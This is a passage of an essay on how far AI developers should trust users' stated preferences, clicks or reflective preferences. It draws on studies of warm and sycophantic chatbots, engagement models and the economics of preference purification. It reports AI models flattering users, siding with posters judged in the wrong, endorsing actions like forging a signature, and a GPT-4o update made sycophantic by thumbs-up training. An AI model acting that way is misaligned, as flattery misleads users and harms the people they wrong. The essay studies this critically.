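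So stated ideals do predict liking, but weakly, and a whole profile of them predicts it better than any single item. Similarly, a developer might learn more from all of a user's settings together than from one slider. Both sexes also underestimated how much attractiveness mattered to them, women more than men, and women overestimated the importance of earning potential, much as office workers overestimated urgency in the email experiment.

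Stated preferences also predict people's judgments better on paper than in person. Eastwick and Finkel point out that men and women differ in what they say they want, and differ in the same way when they judge photographs or written descriptions, but the speed-dating events showed no such difference. This is a reason to be cautious about the sample answers on a settings page, which users judge, like photographs, without any real interaction.

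### Four weeks with a warmer AI

One large experiment followed people's opinions of an AI from the first conversation through a month of use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a steering vector to make the model Llama-3.1-70B more or less "relationship-seeking". They tested five strengths from −1 to +1, in steps of 0.5, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Its answers were cold and formal at low strengths, while at high strengths they contained jokes, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user.

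The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to resemble the census population, and randomly assigned each to one strength. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and after each conversation rated how engaging, likeable and helpful it was from 0 to 100. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the AI.

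In the first session, people rated the warm models (the two positive strengths) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (the two negative strengths). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold models more engaging over time.

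Users still preferred the warm models at the end, but their first impressions had overstated that preference by a factor of nearly three. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed after about twelve more sessions, but nobody knows whether it would have.

Warmth made little difference to how helpful people found the model. The gap was 0.2 points over the month and did not change detectably. Memory had no detectable effect on any of the three ratings, though participants clearly noticed it. For the applicant, this suggests that warm answers may become less charming over a few weeks but still seem about as useful. People found the advice about equally helpful, but that doesn't show it was equally good.

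The most engaging strength was +0.5, and people liked the model less at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. By this explanation, people like some friendliness, but strong displays of emotion and invented stories about the model's own life are more than they expect from a machine. A separate study of 297 people found little loss of coherence at high strengths, so garbled text is unlikely to be the reason. The uncanny valley explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it against others, such as people finding gushing answers tedious.

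A user who sincerely prefers a warm assistant may still get more warmth than they would enjoy if they drag the slider to the end.

They may also get sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) that they didn't request. In automated tests, turning the same vector from −1.5 to +1.5, a wider range than in the trial, raised the model's average sycophancy score from 37% to 89%. So the people with warm models probably got more agreement as well as more friendliness, and their ratings can't show which of the two they enjoyed at first or tired of later.

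### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or keep it going. They usually go together, but someone can reach for their phone every few minutes while enjoying it less than they used to. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar difference between the two in their participants.

The engagingness and likeability ratings measured liking. The main measure of wanting was *separation distress*, which was how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Distress was 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week on average across all levels of warmth, and it rose faster with warmer models. People who had used warm models also became about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Among people who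 had only one session, warmth had no detectable effect on such intentions a month later. As with engagingness, moderate warmth had the largest effects.

This pattern fits the idea that wanting can grow while liking fades, but some of the evidence is weaker than those terms suggest. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, and people can be sad to lose something they liked. The researchers also let participants spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Warm and cold models did not differ overall on this measure, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest one too.

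The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends, and 23% wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. About a quarter of people would show this pattern if each trend rose or fell by chance alone, so the figure is a poor guide to how common dependence is. The comparison between models is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one.

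These findings are worrying because the warmth brought people little or no lasting benefit. After four weeks, people with warm and cold models had the same emotional health, measured by questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and the difference in loneliness and social contact was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates were precise enough to rule out more than a slight benefit from warmth. Warm models did improve people's mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

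The finding of no benefit is solid for warmth but less so for AI use in general, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month of conversations or the single session. People who had discussed policy for a month ended up in better emotional health than the single-session group, while people who had discussed their feelings did not.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that preferences collected in single sessions, as companies usually collect them for training, overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their results support this well for engagingness. They are weaker evidence about declared preferences, because nobody in the trial declared one. Participants were randomly assigned a model and had to keep it. The researchers preferred a steering vector to a prompt because users can't easily prompt a steered model to change its style. ChatGPT users,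 by contrast, can turn down the warmth if they tire of it.

The averages therefore combine people who would have chosen a warm model with people who would have avoided one. People who ask for warmth might keep liking it, and then their declared preference would be more useful than the trial suggests. Or they might be the most likely to become attached. Researchers could test this by having everyone choose a level of warmth at the start, giving half their choice and the rest a random level, and letting everyone choose again after four weeks.

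Even that last choice would be hard to interpret, because a month with a warm model may itself make people want more AI companionship.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which many people had used for over a year, from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. OpenAI later said that subscribers had wanted more time to move creative projects to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

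These users based their request on extended use of the model, not on a label or a sample answer, so neither projection bias nor a flattering first session can easily explain it. If the problem with first preferences is inexperience, their request deserves more trust than a new user's choice of preset.

But wanting something without much liking it would look the same from outside. The reaction could also reflect the familiar gap between sellers' and buyers' prices. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, the sellers' price for a coffee mug was $6.37 and the buyers' price was $1.85. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who would never have chosen GPT-4o over GPT-5 if offered both for the first time might still have objected to losing GPT-4o.

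Users can also endorse a model and be attached to it at the same time. A novelist may miss GPT-4o and also judge, correctly, that it gives better notes on dialogue. Attachment is not always a reason to discount a request, since people are attached to many things they are right to value.

A blind comparison would at least show whether someone prefers GPT-4o for its answers or wants that particular model regardless. Someone who consistently picks GPT-4o's answers without knowing which model wrote them prefers the answers themselves. If they can't tell the answers apart but still want GPT-4o back, they care about having that model, and better answers from its successor won't make up for losing it.

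## Is behaviour a better guide than what users say?

The people who asked for GPT-4o back had already shown, by using it for a year, that they liked something about it. Economists have traditionally trusted that kind of evidence more than what people say, because choosing something means giving something else up. Someone who keeps paying for an assistant gives up money every month, but they can say in a survey that they value honest criticism without giving up anything. So, the argument goes, a developer should watch what users do and adjust the AI to suit.

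Behaviour also doesn't require people to explain themselves. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that replacing behaviour with stated preferences isn't a solution because, as Nisbett and Wilson found, people often don't know how they reached a decision. It recommends using both. The experiments on emails and fiction give the paper's argument some support, since people's choices predicted other choices at least as well as their stated priorities or tastes did.

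Predicting future behaviour is an unfair way to compare past behaviour with stated preferences, because the same influences, good or bad, affect both past and future clicks. A record of someone hitting the snooze button will predict what they do tomorrow morning better than their stated wish to get up at six, but that doesn't mean they want an alarm clock that stops ringing sooner.

The argument that behaviour is a better guide because people must give something up to act is also weaker for chatbots than for purchases. A thumbs-up is free, and typing "tell me more" takes a second or two, so much of what AI companies record as behaviour requires about as little from users as a survey answer.

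### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, showed how a company that only wants to make its users happy can still harm them by trusting their behaviour. They compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. Refilling would have been fine with salad, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the chips away.

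In their model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a deliberate self, which thinks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to leave. The outcome depends on four numbers:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
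- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self wants another.
- **p** is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

On average, a session then has this length and this value to the deliberate self:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with p describe the items that the user looks at after their deliberate self wants to stop. Each of these items makes the session longer but leaves the user worse off by W, because they get nothing from it and could have been doing something else.

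Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The deliberate self wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content more tempting but no better:

| Chance of temptation (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

A company that sees only the number of items will think every change was an improvement. Engagement is highest, at about ten items, just before p reaches 5/6. Once p passes 5/6, a visit does the user more harm than good, so the deliberate self stops visiting and engagement drops to zero.

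Better content could also produce a session of eight items. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.875, the user looks at eight items and gets a value of 8 instead of 2. The company can't use session length to tell these cases apart.

Tempting content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose v = 2 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the session from five items to six and raises its value from 5 to 6. Raising p further to 0.8 lengthens the session to nine items but lowers its value to 4.2. Engagement is therefore a good guide only up to a point, and we can't tell from the session data where that point is.

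The job applicant may keep typing "tell me more" because more advice is useful, or because asking for it is easier than closing the laptop and sending the application. Opening the app again the next day is better evidence that the advice is useful. In the model, the deliberate self makes that decision, so a user who keeps returning must expect to gain something. This assumes that people can predict how a visit will go, and experiments on how well people predict their own tastes give some reason to doubt that.

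Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones. People who most enjoy their unplanned evenings might disagree. Even so, the model shows that a company can't infer what a user wants from session length without knowing why the session was long.

### Tests on tweets and news articles

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether a ranking based on behaviour gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 regular users of Twitter, now X. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets each person would have seen from Twitter's algorithm, which predicted engagement such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants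 then went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

By this measure, the algorithm did slightly better than the plain chronological list overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but worse on political tweets (by 0.18). Its selection contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Time spent and stated wishes therefore conflicted on political tweets, but there was little conflict on tweets in general.

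The researchers also simulated a ranking based on what people said. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept each person's top ten out of about twenty. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than the ones the algorithm chose.

The ranking based on stated preferences also showed people fewer tweets from their political opponents, which explains almost all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility fell because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers felt no better about their opponents than they did with Twitter's algorithm. This suggests that people favour one-sided politics even when they stop to think about what they want to see.

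The small pool of tweets may exaggerate this problem. Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, the selection became much less hostile towards the other side without becoming more one-sided. Participants could also read each tweet as they judged it, so their answers were better informed than a setting chosen in advance would be.

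Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared what people are drawn to with what they would like to be drawn to. They asked 898 people to rate how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles, then used the ratings to train models to predict both preferences for a new person from their reactions to 42 posts. In the main experiment, each of 6,488 people got either the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The ideal recommendations included more personal finance tips and fewer stories about paternity scandals.

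The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two methods would have picked different articles. Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one from a set of ten, and then everyone read the recommended article anyway:

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed the article (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
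| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People offered their ideal article also said they would pay about a fifth more per month for the service. Yet 60% of them had preferred a random article. A company that chose recommendations by counting clicks would have dropped the ones that left people feeling better off.

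But this experiment didn't compare statements with behaviour, because both models learned from survey answers. The answers about what people "actually" wanted produced recommendations that got more clicks, which suggests that people can report their temptations fairly well when asked. The question "What do you want?" on a settings page doesn't make clear whether users should report their temptations or their ideals. The results also come from a single article, and people may think they ought to say that financial advice was worth their time.

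### The agreeable adviser

Researchers worry most that users will be tempted by AI assistants that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since the figure covers a set of posts for which the human rate was zero.

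One study tested AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of actions that were harmful, dishonest or otherwise questionable, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

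For the advice requests and the harmful actions, these rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model took a clear side in 885 of its 3,027 advice answers. The models were also from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds.

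After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable AI rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. With the imagined conflicts, the gap in this willingness was 1 to 1.5 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those given critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given agreeable advice.

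People nevertheless rated the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chats, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the agreeable AI again. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants found the two kinds of AI equally objective.

In the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one AI to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They didn't include a neutral AI because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference in willingness to apologize may therefore come from the critical AI making people more contrite. The ratings show that people prefer support to condemnation,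 but not that they prefer flattery to balanced advice. Each person also talked to only one AI, so nobody chose between them.

The researchers varied whether replies to the imagined conflicts sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply took their side did. An applicant who asks for a warm assistant therefore isn't necessarily asking for one that agrees with them. Developers can still produce both by accident, as happened in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the steering vector raised warmth and sycophancy together.

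### Do people ask for candour and choose flattery?

A user could say "be honest with me" and then reward praise, but no known study compares what people say about wanting candour with how the same people choose between candid and flattering AI. The existing evidence mostly compares one group's statements with another group's choices.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) starts from an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value they wanted from AI. In the paper's own experiments, 200 other people discussed policy questions with an AI and 198 got feedback on emails they had written. The AI had one of four personas: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, the model's default behaviour, a mild flatterer, or a strong flatterer. People found the objective AI less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

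However, neither flatterer got significantly better ratings than the default. In a separate test of how well the personas stuck to correct answers under pressure, the objective AI was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strong flatterer 8.7%. Participants had little chance to notice this difference, because they discussed questions with no correct answer, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Their emails were also about equally good whichever AI had helped. They may have wanted the truth but been unable to tell which AI was better at providing it.

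Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, come closer to observing a choice. They had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

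In a separate group, 228 people had rated emotional support and validation as more important from someone close to them than from an AI. But someone can want these more from a friend and still be glad to get them from an AI, so the ratings don't contradict the choices.

People made that choice after three short chats, so they couldn't know how longer use would affect them. In a separate three-week experiment by the same team, people with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7.

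Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a different result when the choice had consequences. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest or how much to give to strangers, some after talking to an AI. They then said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, with an incentive to answer truthfully. Participants found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. The ordinary chatbot also flattered people, but on average it moved their decisions away from their first inclination, apparently because it also gave them useful information.

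These findings are fairly compatible. The ordinary chatbots were already sycophantic, and more flattery gained nothing in either study that included one for comparison. People seem to like some agreement, and today's models may already supply about as much as they want. The task may matter too, since someone describing a quarrel with a sister probably wants more sympathy than someone choosing an investment.

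Conlon and Schwardmann also recorded whether participants thought of flattery as a drawback of AI. Those who did were swayed by the chatbot about as much as everyone else. Comparing participants' answers with their choice of chatbot would be a rough version of the missing test.

Even a clear mismatch would be hard to interpret, because people don't always recognize agreement as flattery. In an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), people grew suspicious of a chatbot that complimented them and changed its opinion to match theirs. When it changed its opinion without the compliments, many found it more authentic. Someone who asks for candour and then picks the chatbot that agrees without complimenting them may believe they have chosen candour. A better test would tell people afterwards which AI had been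 agreeing with them and let them choose again.

### Thumbs up for a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as those for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

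Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other people's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

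This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer about a whole model, but it is less clear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also found a weaker pull towards flattery than many people assume. In three collections of human judgements about AI answers, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

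A thumbs-up usually reflects a narrow judgment, such as whether the user found a reply pleasant or useful at that moment. Training on many of these ratings gave the model a general habit of pleasing people. The ratings were also pooled across users, so someone who had written "criticize my work bluntly" in their custom instructions got a model shaped partly by other people's enjoyment of praise.

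In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. The company planned to rely more on users' stated preferences after misreading their behaviour.

### When words and clicks disagree

Statements are most likely to mislead when the question is abstract, when one answer sounds more admirable, or when people are predicting something they haven't tried. Behaviour can mislead because a choice may reflect impulse, the person may not see what they are rewarding, and the harm may come later or fall on somebody else. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the person harmed was the friend or relative who didn't get an apology. A developer couldn't learn this from the user's settings or clicks.

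Words and clicks can also agree and still be a poor guide, as when Twitter users kept attacks on their opponents under both rankings.

When users' behaviour conflicts with their stated preferences, it helps to ask whether they could see the thing in dispute. The applicant asked for short answers and can see how long an answer is, so repeated requests for more are fair evidence that the setting doesn't suit the task. If the requests come only with cover letters, the setting may be too broad, whereas requests after almost every answer suggest that the answers leave too much out. If the requests come mainly after midnight, nerves are a more likely cause.

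Suppose the applicant had asked for blunt criticism, then given a thumbs-up to kind comments that missed the weak opening paragraph. They didn't know the paragraph was weak when they clicked. The thumbs-up shows they enjoyed the comments, but it gives the developer no reason to think they no longer want criticism.

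## Should reflection overrule what users declare?

The applicant didn't know their opening paragraph was weak when they asked for warmth or when they gave the kind comments a thumbs-up. A developer might therefore set aside both the request and the rating, and ask what the applicant would want if they knew everything relevant. Philosophers have used this idea to define what is good for a person, and economists use a narrower version to decide which choices are mistakes.

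### The fully informed user

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person vividly and repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, and any desire that would survive this counts as rational. Someone who wants to be a barrister because of television dramas might stop wanting it after thinking hard about what barristers do all day.

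In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for you is what a fully informed you would want for you as you are now. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for him. The informed self advises the actual self rather than replacing it. An applicant who knew everything wouldn't need comments on the cover letter, but would still want the real applicant to get them.

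The cover letter is an easy case, because a single missing fact explains the mistake. It is harder to say how warm a fully informed applicant would want an assistant to be for six months. David Sobel argued in 1994 that people can learn some things about a life only by living it, and that living one way can stop them from appreciating another. Someone used to constant encouragement may find plain answers cruel, and someone used to plain answers may find encouragement silly. To compare the two fairly, a person would have to experience each without the influence of the other, then remember both at once. Sobel doubted that anyone could appreciate all the lives they might lead from a single viewpoint. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that someone who managed it might be so different from you that you would have no reason to care what they wanted for you.

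L. A. Paul's 2014 work on "transformative" experiences raises a related problem. Before having a first child, people can't know what being a parent will be like, and afterwards they may care about different things. Parents who say they are glad they had a child are judging by values that the child helped to give them. A year of confiding in an AI companion might change a user that much, though few tone settings could.

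*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats informed preferences as only a partial solution for AI. When users change their minds because they learned something, an assistant can try to work out what they would want once informed. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to bad circumstances. In those cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information can't determine which to follow.

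### Looking for a preference under the mistakes

Economists usually require less than full information. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a method that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in the late 2000s. The method separates the options from circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as their order on a menu. If someone picks one option over another in all circumstances, an adviser should respect that. If the choice varies, the adviser discards any choices made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out their plans. If the remaining choices conflict, the method does not rank the options.

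Suppose the applicant picks whichever style is preselected, Friendly the first time and Efficient the second. If they were half asleep the first time, the method keeps only the second choice and recommends Efficient, but if they were equally alert both times, it recommends neither.

Other economists try to reconstruct the consistent preferences a person would have acted on without errors in reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Infante and colleagues object that such preferences may not exist. For example, people who own a coffee mug value it much more than people who don't. This gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it which valuation is mistaken.

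Households that pay more than they need to for identical electricity would presumably rather pay less, and Infante and colleagues accept that an economist can call this an error. This case is clear because anyone can rank electricity tariffs by price without consulting the customer, whereas there is no comparable ranking for mugs or for warmth in an assistant.

Their main argument is a thought experiment about a cafeteria. Joe takes the cream cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but also unlimited information, intelligence, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Those facts may still not settle which is better overall, since there is no formula for how much health a given pleasure is worth. SuperReasoner could then take whatever is at the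 front without making an error. If so, removing Joe's mistakes wouldn't reveal a hidden preference for either.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification depends on an imaginary "inner rational agent", trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences are always complete and consistent. According to Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Hausman replied that a purified preference is only an account of what matters most to a real person, who can confirm or dispute it. *The Econ within or the Econ above* also defends purification without assuming an inner agent. Its defence relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons.

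These replies address the objection to the strange picture of the mind, but not the problem in the cafeteria example, because someone's attitudes can be fully coherent and still not rank cake against fruit.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that economists differ mainly in which of two principles they use to infer welfare from people's choices. One is that welfare shouldn't depend on context, and the other is that consumers are sovereign. A developer also has to pick between them if the applicant's choice of style depends on the default. Searching for the applicant's real preference assumes that they have one that doesn't depend on the default. Accepting whatever they saved avoids that assumption, but gives the default a lot of influence.

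### What people do about their own contradictions

If purified preferences are something a person can confirm or dispute, researchers can show people their contradictions and see what they do. The statistician Leonard Savage tried this on himself in 1954, after his answers to two questions about gambles broke a rule of his own theory. The gambles pay out on a draw from 100 lottery tickets:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
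|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The table shows why these preferences conflict. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble you choose, so only the first eleven tickets can matter. On those tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage switched to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He could have become just as consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because the rule doesn't determine which preference should change.

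Participants in a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky were less willing to change their choices. They read arguments for and against Savage's rule, and violations persisted even after they had read the case for it. For decades, many researchers took this as a sign that people meant what they chose.

Before showing people any conflict between their choices and the rules, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked which rules they wanted to follow. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, considered six standard rules of rational choice. One rule was that someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. Choosing a rule meant letting it make a decision for them, with real money at stake. About 85% chose each rule, while only about 10% chose deliberately silly opposites, such as picking C over A.

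The participants then picked between lotteries, and those who had chosen a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When the researchers showed them the 468 conflicts between their lottery choices and the rules they had chosen, they responded as follows:

- In 47% of cases, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule.
- In 13%, they gave up the rule and kept their choices.
- In 37%, they left the conflict as it was.
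- In the other 3%, they did both or made changes that still broke the rule.

People who resolved a conflict usually sided with the rule, but more than a third of conflicts remained. People fixed 79% of cases where they had given two different answers to the same question, but only 29% of cases where they had picked a lottery that was plainly worse under a rule they had endorsed. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't say whether people had reservations about that rule or just didn't follow the explanation.

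Some people may have revised their choices because they were willing to obey any rule on the screen. People who had chosen both a sensible rule and its opposite changed their lottery choices in 40% of conflicts with the sensible rule and 19% of conflicts with its opposite. These people may have been unusually confused or compliant, but the comparison suggests that the 47% figure overstates how often people recognized a mistake.

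Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about retirement investments. When two answers conflicted, the survey displayed both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both or differently. The 237 students who repeated the task two to four weeks later revised conflicting answers 46% of the time. When asked about answers that already agreed, they revised them only 1.9% of the time. Over the two sessions, conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%.

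The 1.9% shows that students didn't change their answers just because someone asked. It doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent, since students who see two clashing answers side by side can guess what the researcher hopes for. Benjamin and colleagues accept that any method like theirs has this problem. But the students didn't give in on everything, since conflicts with one rule, about whether an outcome they had escaped should affect their choice, didn't become less common.

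Removing the conflicts had no clear effect on how cautious the students were on average, though the estimates were noisy. A developer who hopes to predict a user's considered preference would therefore have to ask which answer the user would keep, even knowing that the answers conflict and that the user would want to resolve this.

These experiments also gave people more help than they usually get. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that the studies in this area all involve some "education" or "preaching". The experiments also rely on agreed rules, and nobody has a rule for how to combine warmth and brevity. If the applicant wants short answers about dress codes and long ones about cover letters, it would be wrong to tell them that their preferences contradict each other.

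### Whose decision is it?

Even if a developer could reliably predict what each user would want on reflection, it wouldn't follow that the developer may act on the prediction instead of the request. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the individual is sovereign "over his own body and mind". He thought other people may reason or plead with someone, but may not force them to do something merely because it would be better for them. On this view, a declared preference is partly an instruction, like a customer asking a barber to take an inch off.

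Robert Sugden, one of the critics of purification, reaches a similar position without assuming that people know their own minds. Under his opportunity criterion, an arrangement is better the more opportunity it gives people to get whatever they want when they want it, even if their wants are inconsistent. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's larger aim as replacing the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one. Roughly, a contractarian economist recommends what people could agree to for their own reasons, instead of advising a planner who maximizes their welfare. By the opportunity criterion, a user who wants warmth on Monday and bluntness on Tuesday should be able to have both, without anyone having to work out which preference is authentic.

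But respecting what users say is no guide when they haven't said anything. Somebody still has to decide what the assistant does for people who have never opened the settings page, just as the cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter.

The case for deference is easiest to judge with particular requests. Suppose the applicant turns warmth up without knowing that the same control makes the assistant more agreeable, as the steering vector did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Mill discussed a similar case, in which a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. A settings page almost always has time for a warning. The developer can explain what the control does, or separate warmth from agreement,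 and let the applicant choose again. Someone who cares only about informed preferences would recommend the same thing, so the two sides agree on this case.

They do disagree about an applicant who knows that blunt criticism would improve their chances but finds it miserable and asks for encouragement only. Nobody else is worse off for this choice. A fully informed version of the applicant might want them to hear the criticism, in which case hearing it would be good for them on Railton's account. That would still leave open who gets to decide. Infante and colleagues make the same separation when they discuss how to measure welfare without assuming that governments should maximize it.

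Deferring to the user seems right here, within limits. The assistant can mention once that the letter has a problem and offer to explain. It shouldn't call the opening paragraph excellent, because someone who asks for encouragement isn't asking for false statements. An applicant can recover from a mediocre cover letter, but the argument for deference weakens as the harm becomes more serious or harder to undo, and developers have their own rules for such cases.

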